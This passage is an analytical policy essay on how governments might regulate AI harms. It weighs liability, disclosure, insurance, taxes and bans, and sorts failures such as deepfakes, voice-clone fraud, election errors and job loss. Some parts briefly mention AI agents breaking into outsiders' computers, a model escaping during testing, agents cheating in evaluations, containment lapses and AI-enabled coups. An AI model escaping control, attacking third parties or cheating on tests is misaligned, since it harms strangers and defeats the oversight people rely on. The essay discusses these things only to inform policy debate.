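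State legislators have a further reason to overregulate, because much of the cost falls outside their state. California, for example, requires companies to publish documentation about their training data, which in effect sets a national standard. State legislators introduced roughly 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted about 100, far fewer than the "1,200 different AI laws in the states" that Sacks worried about in Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026).

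ICLE wants Congress to stop states from regulating how companies design and train models, but let states enforce general laws. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that most states could exceed. The country can also learn from state experiments. In Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026), Kevin Frazier cites Utah, which relaxes some rules so companies can test AI under closer supervision. Frazier wants to leave frontier models to the federal government, so for him the value of an experiment depends on whether one state can run it without setting policy for the others.

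### Power gathered in the state

Matthew Petti argues in the libertarian magazine Reason that the AI safety movement is making AI less safe. He thinks would-be regulators, including the heads of AI companies, are pushing to keep the technology in the hands of an unaccountable monopoly. He argues that banning uncontrolled research would leave the public without an understanding of what AI can do or the tools to defend itself against harmful uses. He also doubts the assumptions behind fears of AI, such as the idea that a self-improving AI would rapidly get out of control.

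Petti relies mainly on *AI 2027*, a pair of scenarios by researchers worried about AI. In the happier one, the US government forces the companies to merge under presidential control, and a world government run by AI follows. *AI 2027* does not propose legislation, and most of the laws discussed so far require companies to publish, test or insure. His argument is much stronger against a ban or a forced merger than against a duty to report accidents, which would give the public more information.

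Ball shares the worry about concentrated power but extends it to companies. He told Wiblin that a company worth $50 trillion would be a very big problem, and that widely available open models might be a remedy that early regulation would destroy. Sacks described his disagreement with Amodei in similar terms in a post that Kahn quotes, writing that Amodei thinks the most advanced AI is too powerful to spread widely, while Sacks's side thinks it is too powerful to concentrate.

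Events in 2026 suggest that the state can still exercise power over AI companies when it refuses to write rules for them. In June the administration temporarily restricted foreign access to an Anthropic model and managed the launch of one of OpenAI's. Executives who had supported deregulation called this improvised system worse than anything the Biden administration had proposed, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026). The Pentagon relied on laws written for other purposes in its designation of Anthropic. A statute that sets out who must do what gives companies something to challenge in court, so people who fear state power have a reason to want a narrow one.

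### Waiting and learning

Thierer told a House subcommittee in 2024 that America should treat AI as it treated the internet in the 1990s, when freedom to innovate was the default. He objects to presuming that new AI services are harmful until proven safe, and would regulate what systems do rather than how companies build them. His evidence is that 18 of the 25 largest digital companies are American, while Europe, which chose heavier rules, has almost none. But America also had deeper capital markets and one large market with a common language, and counting big companies doesn't measure the harm they did.

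Thierer would preserve Section 230, the law that shields online services from most lawsuits over what their users post, and ideally extend it to new AI systems. That would remove much of the liability that Sacks and Bessent offer as the alternative to regulation, so someone who wants to rely on courts can't adopt Thierer's whole programme.

ICLE argues on economic grounds that regulations are hard to undo, so a government that waits keeps the option of writing a better rule once it has seen what goes wrong. ICLE's model is a 2004 law on commercial spaceflight that barred the aviation regulator from setting safety rules for the people on board unless there was a serious incident. Passengers had to be told the risks in writing and consent to them. The industry grew, and ICLE thinks the regulator now has enough data to write good rules.

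The regulator kept its power to license launches in order to protect the general public, so the law left only customers to judge the risk for themselves, and they had accepted it. This precedent supports patience with harm to AI's customers but is little guide to handling agents that break into other companies. The pause has also been hard to end. Congress first set it to expire in 2012 and has extended it several times, most recently to 2028.

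*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a society that learns over time how dangerous a new technology is, and in which some sectors can't abandon the technology once they adopt it. The best policy in this model is to adopt it slowly at first and faster later. Companies that don't bear all the harm adopt it too quickly. If the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a faster-improving technology should be adopted more slowly, because people would have more to lose. Acemoglu and Lensman find that one rule for all sectors helps but is usually not enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* describes the best combination as a tax on machine learning and limits on its use in particular sectors.

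The two sides disagree mainly about whether the harm can be undone and how people find out about it. Suppose a product would bring people $400 million a year, but there is a 10% chance that it is dangerous and would cause $10 billion of harm in its first year.

- If a year of testing would reveal the danger, waiting loses $400 million and avoids $1 billion of expected harm. Waiting is better by $600 million.
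- If the company could withdraw the product after only $500 million of damage, the expected harm is $50 million. Releasing it at once is better by $350 million.
- If only real use reveals the danger, a year's wait loses $400 million and teaches nobody anything.

Gans (2024) found that when people learn about AI's harms by using it, the case for delaying adoption weakens and can become a case for speeding it up, especially if adoption can be reversed. In *The right way to regulate AI* (Oman Observer), he recommended small experiments that reveal harms while they can still be limited. He cited social media as a warning, because many people now suspect that it damages children's mental health, but it is too widespread for a simple rule to fix.

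In the example, releasing the product to 1% of customers for a year would bring in $4 million and cause $10 million in expected harm. For a net cost of $6 million, everyone would learn whether the product is safe. This calculation assumes that the harm is proportional to the number of users and appears during the trial. It would not hold for an agent that behaves well until it has enough access to do serious damage, or for a model whose weights anyone can copy on the first day.

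*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) combines both kinds of learning in one model. People learn about a technology by scaling it up, which may commit them to a dangerous one, and by waiting, which delays the benefits. It proves that a cap on how fast the technology can grow, adjusted as people learn, gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the company wants and however it learns. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one is a crude version of such a cap. The proof doesn't cover how a regulator would measure the growth of AI, which is the hard part in practice, or what to do about developers abroad.

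Ball opposed SB 1047, California's first major AI safety bill, in 2024, but supported SB 53 a year later after seeing what newer models could do. His exceptions to waiting include biological threats and the switch to encryption that quantum computers can't break. He also thinks markets, insurance and liability won't deal efficiently with very unlikely catastrophes, and that government is best suited to handle them.

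### How much each tool requires the state to know

The tools available to a government differ in how much it must know before they do more good than harm.

| Tool | What the state must know | Consequence of a mistake in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | After a disaster, who caused it and how much damage it did | If the courts blame the wrong company, the right one has no reason to buy the safeguard |
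| Disclosure | Which facts matter and whether companies report them truthfully | The company spends money on reports that help nobody |
| Compulsory insurance | How much cover to require | With less than $4 billion of cover, the safeguard saves the insurer too little to pay for itself |
| Tax on expected harm | The size of the disaster and its probability with and without the safeguard | The company buys too little safety or too much |
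| Licensing that requires specific measures | All of that, plus what each measure costs | A rule requiring the $150 million measure loses $50 million |
| Ban | Whether a product's total harm exceeds its total benefits, including benefits nobody has discovered yet | People lose the whole value of the product |

Officials need to know less to set a tax than to write a mandate, because under a tax the company compares the costs. Suppose they know that the safeguard cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point but are unsure how much damage a disaster would do. A tax based on any estimate between $4 billion and $15 billion would lead the company to buy the $40 million safeguard and reject the $150 million measure. Officials who had to choose the measure themselves would also need to know its price. The tax fails if officials can't tell a product with a 2% chance of disaster from one with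 a 1% chance, and for most AI risks they currently can't.

Insurance and liability shift that question to the insurer or the company, and they work only if that party can answer it. Licensing can avoid part of the problem by requiring a company to show that its methods are sound, though officials must then judge the methods. Officials need the least detail to impose a ban, but they must make the broadest judgment. A ban is easiest to justify when a particular use has little benefit and could do enormous harm, as with a public model that gives complete instructions for a biological weapon.

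A badly designed combination of policy tools can weaken liability, the tool that requires the least from officials. If following a safety rule protects a company from lawsuits, the company loses its reason to correct for mistakes in the rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that obeying AI legislation should not shield companies from liability, and agrees with him.

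Disclosure rules are the least expensive intervention to get wrong. If they cost each of six frontier developers $5 million a year and proved useless, the total waste would be $30 million a year. Their benefits are hard to measure, and ICLE argues that disclosures and audits have little connection with safety. But a government that intends to wait and learn needs reports of what has gone wrong, and companies have reasons to withhold them. For these reasons, Ball supports transparency rules and whistleblower protection, which he expects to help in almost any future.

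## AI failures sorted one by one

Governments can choose between liability, disclosure, insurance and bans, but they also have to decide which AI failures need any of them. Two earlier classifications of AI risks help with this, though both leave out factors that affect the choice.

### Two earlier sortings

In 2024, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, assigned a type of policy to each of 28 common worries about AI. *Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns* recommends new regulation aimed at AI for only four of them and general regulation, such as a national privacy law, for six. For thirteen others, ITIF preferred measures such as research funding, testing standards or retraining. It thought the last five needed no new policy.

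ITIF sorts failures by remedy, so its categories don't show who a failure harms or why a company would let it happen. They also don't show how strict a rule is. One of the four AI-specific regulations is guidance telling banks not to identify callers by voice alone, while AI help with biological weapons falls under general regulation, because ITIF would rather tighten control of laboratories. There is no category for lawsuits, although ITIF often relies on existing law. The list also omits AI agents that break into other people's computers without being told to.

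ITIF found too little evidence about emotional attachment to chatbots to recommend anything, and families have since sued over several deaths. It also urged Congress to outlaw sharing sexual deepfakes (fake images of real people), which Congress did in 2025.

Trout sorts accidents by who suffers and by how large and frequent they are, with these examples for AI:

| | Harm to customers | Harm to third parties |
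|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A user follows a model's bad advice and suffers a minor loss | A model reproduces someone's copyrighted work |
| Rare and above $100 million | A coding agent puts a bug into a major technology platform, and systems shut down widely | A model escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes |

Customers push companies hardest to prevent the accidents in the first column. The grid covers only accidents, because a wrongdoer can't buy insurance for a deliberate attack. It therefore leaves out fraud, deepfakes, weapons and influence campaigns. Trout also leaves out accidents that victims could help prevent, and frequent disasters, since AI activity and investment would probably collapse if engineers couldn't stop them. The grid also doesn't show whether victims can identify the company that harmed them.

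### The five tests applied

The next table applies the five tests to eleven failures. "Public rules needed" means that customers, courts, insurers and investors together would probably leave much of the harm in place. Many entries are judgements rather than measurements.

| Failure | Does it fall on the customer? | Can buyers see the risk? | Can victims trace it to a company? | Can the company pay? | Does a rival gain if the company is careful? | Verdict |
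|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers and faulty code sold to businesses | Mostly | Often, by testing | Yes | Usually | Little | Markets suffice |
| Emotional harm to vulnerable users | Yes | Rarely | Yes, but the cause is hard to prove | Large companies can | Yes, if users like the harmful feature | Markets plus courts |
| Discriminatory screening | No | Only with an audit | Sometimes | Usually | Little | Markets plus courts |
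| Agents damaging outsiders | No | Rarely | If the logs survive | Not for the largest accidents | Yes | Markets plus courts, with public rules for the largest accidents |
| Sexual deepfakes | No | Yes, but some want the feature | The toolmaker often, the user rarely | The toolmaker can | Yes | Public rules needed |
| Impersonation fraud | No | No | Rarely | The fraudster usually can't | A little | Public rules needed |
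| Wrong voting information | Partly | Rarely | Yes | Yes, but a lost vote has no price | Little | Disputed |
| Influence campaigns | No | No | Rarely | The attacker is out of reach | Little | Public rules needed |
| Many firms failing together | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes | Public rules needed |
| Help with weapons | No | No | Rarely | No | Yes | Public rules needed |
| Loss of control | No | No | Probably | No | Yes | Public rules needed |

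### Failures that contracts and courts can handle

A business that buys a chatbot or a coding agent can test it, write promises into the contract and stop paying. In 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm refunded part of its fee for a government report written with AI's help, after an academic noticed citations to nonexistent works that the government had missed. Firms also pay when their AI's mistakes harm customers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds, and it rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Markets therefore suffice for most wrong answers and faulty code sold to businesses. They would not suffice if most of the damage from faulty AI code fell on people other than the buyer, as Catalini and colleagues fear.

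Customer pressure is weaker when users enjoy what harms them, which is why the lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI matter. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Many of them would have been suicidal anyway, so this is an estimate of how many vulnerable people the chatbot reaches, not how many it harms. Courts can deal with the gravest individual cases. But if chatbots slightly raised the risk for millions of users, hardly any family could prove that a chatbot caused a particular death, and only a public rule could address the harm.

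The applicants that screening software rejects are not its customers, but the economist Gary Becker argued in 1957 that competition still hurts employers who discriminate, because they lose good workers to rivals. That pressure is weak when good applicants are plentiful, since an employer whose software wrongly rejects ten good candidates loses nothing if it hires an eleventh who is just as good.

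Employers also can't easily tell which candidates their software favours. In 2024 researchers at the University of Washington gave three language models identical CVs under different names. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of the comparisons and names associated with women in only 11%. In 2025 Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that newer models instead favoured Black and female candidates once the prompts included realistic details about the employer. Neither study measured real hiring decisions.

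ITIF thinks existing civil rights law covers biased AI and wants the government to work on better data and standard disclosures about models. The law does apply, but an applicant needs evidence from many decisions to prove bias. Derek Mobley, who says more than 100 employers rejected him, sued the software company Workday instead of the employers. In 2024 a federal judge let him argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, and in 2025 she allowed other applicants over 40 to join. Workday denies discriminating. Suing the supplier brings thousands of decisions into one case, which makes a pattern easier to see.

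New York City's disclosure rule has done less so far. Since 2023 it has required employers to publish bias audits of automated hiring tools, but researchers who checked 391 employers found only 18 audits, partly because each employer decides whether its tool falls under the law. Federal enforcement has also weakened, because President Trump told agencies in 2025 to give low priority to cases about rules that are neutral on paper but harm one group more. Markets and courts can still handle most of this problem if suits like Mobley's succeed. If judges decide that suppliers aren't liable, or applicants can't obtain the rejection rates for each group, a compulsory audit with a clearer definition of which tools it covers would be worth its cost.

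When AI agents damage outsiders, the developer is usually easier to find than a fraudster, and the Hugging Face cases will show how far courts can hold developers liable. If judges rule that OpenAI owed Hugging Face no duty of care, or can't be liable without intent, liability will not restrain such tests unless legislators change the law. Public rules are necessary in any case for damage that exceeds what a developer can pay.

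### Hidden users

Sexual deepfakes are made by users whom the victims may never identify. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, offered image editing to all users from December 2025, and people soon used it to undress women and children in ordinary photographs. Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, reports that users made millions of such images and that Elon Musk praised X's user growth while this was happening.

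On 23 November 2026 Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which owns both X and Grok's developer, over sexualized images made with AI. According to Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*, Virginia alleges that most major developers had built in safeguards against such images and that Musk's companies left them out to attract users. Virginia also says that restricting image generation to paying users only made the abuse profitable. The company replies that it tightened its protections promptly when "bad actors" misused the tool, and that those people should face prosecution. It has also sued a man who made such images of adults and children, as Moon (2026) reports in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*.

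Virginia's allegation, if true, means that customer pressure made the product more harmful. Even full liability might not fix this. Suppose a loosely restricted image generator earns the AI company $120 million and causes $100 million of harm to the people in the pictures. If every victim sued and won, the company would still be $20 million ahead and would keep the feature. The feature would pass a test that counted only money, but most people don't think the pleasure of degrading someone can make up for the harm. That is a reason to prohibit such images instead of making the company pay for the harm they cause.

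American law now does both to some degree. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including deepfakes, and requires platforms to remove an image and its copies within 48 hours of a request (FTC notice, 2026). Victims can report platforms that don't comply to the FTC (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). The commission sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May 2026, according to Newsroom America. The Justice Department has also seized websites that published fake nudes of famous women (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026).

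These measures mostly apply after someone has published the image. Virginia and Oregon are suing the toolmaker under consumer protection law. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation and the surrender of profits. Both states say the companies misled the public about safeguards, and Oregon also says that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). Courts have not yet decided either case.

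Minnesota went further and banned "nudification" technology, and the developer sued to block the law. Mike Masnick, who founded the blog Techdirt and condemns such apps, thinks the ban is so broad that it violates the constitutional protection of speech. A narrower duty to block sexual images of identifiable people would face fewer objections. Public rules are necessary here, but the right ones depend on where the images come from. If most abusers switched to open-weight image models on their own computers, rules for companies like SpaceX would prevent little of the abuse, and governments would have to rely mainly on getting images removed and prosecuting abusers.

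Even a minimal state must fight impersonation fraud, so the dispute is about who besides the fraudster should have to prevent it. Some scammers use AI to clone a relative's voice and pretend the relative is in trouble. The FBI first counted AI-related scams separately in its 2025 figures. Of the nearly $21 billion lost to online crime, KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) attributes $893 million to these scams, across 22,364 complaints, or about $40,000 per complaint. Older adults lost $352 million of the $893 million, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans.

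The FBI thinks the AI figures may be too low. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI could confirm the use of AI in only $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams, and that victims often can't tell that a voice or video was fake. The figures also don't show how much of the money fraudsters would have stolen without AI.

Companies whose services scammers use could stop some of these scams, but the victims are often not their customers. When Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning products in 2025, four had no real check that the speaker had agreed to be cloned. Banks can delay suspicious payments, and platforms can refuse fraudulent advertisements. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims who were tricked into sending money, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, and they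 may deduct £100, which gives customers some reason to stay careful. The Federal Trade Commission is considering whether its impersonation rule should also cover how platforms target advertisements.

Public rules like these are necessary as long as fraudsters stay hidden. If voice-cloning companies had to verify their customers and could match a fake recording to an account, victims could more often find someone to sue, and fewer other rules would be needed.

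### Elections

About half of American adults use chatbots, and about 42% of those who do search for information with them, according to a Pew survey cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). In the months before the 2026 midterm elections, a non-profit commissioned a test of seven AI products with questions taken from Google's search suggestions. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, report that 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote stated a wrong or outdated fact. They also report that 5.9% could have made a voter miss a deadline, try to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step.

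Claude gave wrong or outdated answers about voting a third of the time, Copilot a quarter of the time and ChatGPT a tenth of the time. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the non-profit says it got similar results on the website. Claude's agents had cheated far less than most in Gray Swan's tests, so a customer can't infer one kind of reliability from another.

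Other tests also found many errors. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers were incomplete or outdated. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots write more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every American county. The chatbots failed to name the congressional district in 48% of cases, and ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that did not exist. OpenAI and Anthropic had partnerships to supply reliable election information, but these did not prevent such errors.

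Companies face little private pressure to fix chatbots' wrong election answers. Many users pay nothing, and a wrong deadline looks right until it has passed. A voter who misses an election has no financial loss to claim in court, and much of the harm falls on everyone who lives under the result. But publicity can help, and Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's election answers.

Part of the remedy may be better public information. The non-profit found that 32% of Spanish questions about voting got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. It also found that only 15% of the official sources cited in Spanish answers were pages in Spanish. Election offices could provide a public good by publishing dates and rules in several languages and in a format chatbots can easily use. A duty to give accurate answers is harder to justify because it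 would make the government a judge of speech about elections, and people disagree about whether a binding rule is worth that. None of these tests measured how many people failed to vote because of a chatbot's answer, which would make the dispute easier to settle.

Influence campaigns involve deliberate deceit, often by foreign governments. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian campaigns, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. The Iranian operators placed nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists, but their AI-written comments on social media attracted little attention.

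OpenAI removed these accounts voluntarily. It can only report the campaigns it catches, so outsiders can't tell how many it misses. Operators can also move to an open-weight model that nobody monitors. Even on a minimal view of government, the state should identify such operators and warn the public, but in February 2025 the Justice Department disbanded the FBI task force that did some of this work.

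ITIF would require campaigns to label deceptive media, whether or not they used AI to make it, but would not hold email services or social networks responsible. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes, one for violating free speech. The evidence supports public action against the operators more than rules about what people may post. Proof that AI campaigns had changed many votes would strengthen the case for stricter rules on content, though judges would still limit them.

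### Many firms using one model

Two firms that rely on the same model can fail on the same day for the same reason. ITIF compares this to farmers who all plant one crop, and notes that a shared algorithm can produce worse decisions overall than less accurate people would. Suppose five employers each have their own recruiter, who independently rejects 20% of good applicants. The chance that all five reject the same good applicant is about 1 in 3,000. If all five instead use one program that rejects only 10% of good applicants, each employer makes fewer mistakes, but 1 good applicant in 10 gets no offer from anyone. Sharing can also help. Economists found that more centralised systems for assigning school places gave better results.

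The danger is greater in services that everyone needs. Suppose ten banks use the same model, and any five of them could handle everyone's payments. Each year the model has a 1% chance of a fault that stops all ten, which would cost the economy $10 billion, so the expected loss is $100 million a year. If five banks switched to a second model with unrelated faults, the chance of all ten stopping would fall to 0.01% and the expected loss to $1 million. Switching would cost $10 million per bank, or $50 million in total, and would reduce the expected loss by $99 million a year. But a bank that switched alone would spend $10 million without reducing that loss, so no bank switches.

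In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion. Delta Air Lines put its own losses at about $500 million and sued. CrowdStrike replied that their contract limited its liability to a few million dollars. Contracts with individual customers rarely cover the extra damage caused by everyone failing at once.

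Unlike any single bank, a regulator can ask all banks which suppliers they share. Under a European law that took effect in January 2025, financial supervisors can designate technology suppliers as critical and oversee them directly. They designated 19 that November. Similar public rules make sense for AI in payments, electricity and hospitals, while an ordinary shop can decide for itself how to prepare for an AI failure. Requiring essential services to keep a second model as a backup may not help much. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025 and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If models from different developers tend to fail together, regulators should instead require these services to have a way of working without AI.

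### Weapons and loss of control

Private pressure is weakest on the last two failures in the table, weapons and loss of control, because the victims are strangers and the damage could far exceed any company's wealth. For weapons, the most important question is how much help a model gives. In 2024 ITIF compared the help a chatbot gave would-be weapon makers to stepping over a kerb, but a year later Anthropic could not rule out meaningful help and turned on stricter filters. If tests showed that models added nothing to what a library offers, controls on laboratories and DNA orders would be enough. For loss of control, public rules would be less necessary if developers could show that their containment works, but more than 80 lapses at OpenAI suggest that it does not yet.

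### Job loss

The five tests don't fit job loss, because the harm reaches people through prices and wages. Suppose a publisher pays a translator $60,000 a year, and an AI system can now do the same work for $10,000. The publisher switches, and the translator takes another job at $45,000. The translator loses $15,000 a year, and the publisher or its readers gain $50,000, so together they are $35,000 better off. When an escaped agent wrecks a stranger's computer, by contrast, the stranger's loss produces no matching gain for anyone else.

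Economists call the translator's loss a *pecuniary externality*, a harm that works through market prices. It is not normally a market failure, because making the publisher pay for it would discourage a change that leaves people better off in total. The loss is still real, and whether to share the gains is a question of fairness. ITIF would help displaced workers with training and income support, which it classes as general policies rather than regulation. Nozick would object to taxing other people to fund this.

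Some economists think automation can also make people worse off in total. Suppose the AI system costs $50,000 instead, and the translator can't find other work for a year but values the free time at $20,000. The publisher saves $10,000 and the translator loses $40,000. Both would do better if the translator kept the job for $45,000, but minimum wages, union contracts or mistrust can prevent that deal.

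Taxes can also encourage companies to automate too much. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at 25.5% to 33.5% and software and equipment at about 5%, so a company may replace a worker with a machine that costs society more. This is a government failure, and a supporter of small government could fix it by cutting taxes on wages. Catalini and colleagues expect a shortage of experienced staff, which would be an ordinary externality because a firm that stops training juniors passes part of the cost to other firms.

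Acemoglu argues more broadly that companies put too much research into saving labour because they ignore the value of wages to society, as Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) summarise in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*. But companies also do too little research in general, since others build on their work without paying, so a policy that discourages automation could suppress useful inventions too. Bryan and Teodoridis want regulators to identify the exact market failure before acting, and suggest that universities may be better placed to develop AI that complements workers.

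The United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in 2026 than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to a November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from firms hiring fewer people, not from layoffs. The report names AI as a possible cause.

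The timing fits AI, since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but interest rates also rose sharply from 2022 and many firms had overhired during the pandemic. Comparisons between workers are more informative. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers, after allowing for shocks that hit whole firms. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that AI had almost no effect on earnings or hours through 2024. Both studies predate the AI agents of 2026.

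The employment figures don't support a claim of mass unemployment. ITIF dismissed that claim in 2024, but it also assumed that human-level AI might take decades or never arrive, and that assumption looks much weaker now. Even if AI caused the entire gap, the figures would not show whether the change was inefficient. Researchers would also need to know what happened to the people firms didn't hire. If most found work that paid nearly as well, the case for intervention would rest on fairness alone. The efficiency argument would be much stronger if many stayed out of work for years or firms ran short of experienced staff.

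### Concentrated power

Part of the harm from a monopoly is also a transfer. Suppose an AI company has no rivals and spends $2 a year to serve each customer. A hundred million people value the product at $20 a year and another 50 million at $10. Charging $20 makes a profit of $1.8 billion and charging $10 makes $1.2 billion, so the company charges $20. The first group's overpayment goes to the company's owners. But the other 50 million go without a product worth $8 more to each of them than it costs to provide, and that $400 million loss is a market failure in the usual sense because nobody gains it.

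Acemoglu expects the cost of building the largest models to leave only a few companies in the market. ITIF replied in 2024 that newcomers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral had built leading models without the social media companies' data, and that competition law could deal with any abuse. The market still has several strong developers and a supply of cheap open-weight models, so the evidence so far supports ITIF's view. That would change if prices rose and customers had no good alternatives. Rules for frontier developers could cause this by keeping newcomers out.

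Ownership across several markets is harder to judge. ITIF thinks companies that own everything from data centres to apps can compete harder with one another. But SpaceX owns both Grok and X, so one company supplied the tool that made the sexual images and the network that spread them, and victims had no independent platform to appeal to. Breaking up such groups would not necessarily make AI safer. Bryan and Teodoridis cite work by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole in which fierce competition makes it harder for a scrupulous company to win sales, but also means it has less profit to lose by being scrupulous.

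Political power has no market price. A company that uses its wealth to weaken a law harms people who never dealt with it, and they can't sue over an election or a lobbying campaign. Because courts and customers offer little protection, the usual remedies are public measures such as competition law, limits on conflicts of interest and open government.

The state can also gather power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people who seize power illegally have always needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that AI systems loyal to a few leaders could remove that check. ITIF wanted new AI-specific regulation for only four of its 28 worries. One was government surveillance, for which it proposed rules on when police need a warrant. People who want a minimal state have more reason than most to support such limits, because no customer,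 insurer or investor can restrain a government that controls the police and the army. The limits become more urgent as governments hand over more police and military work to AI.
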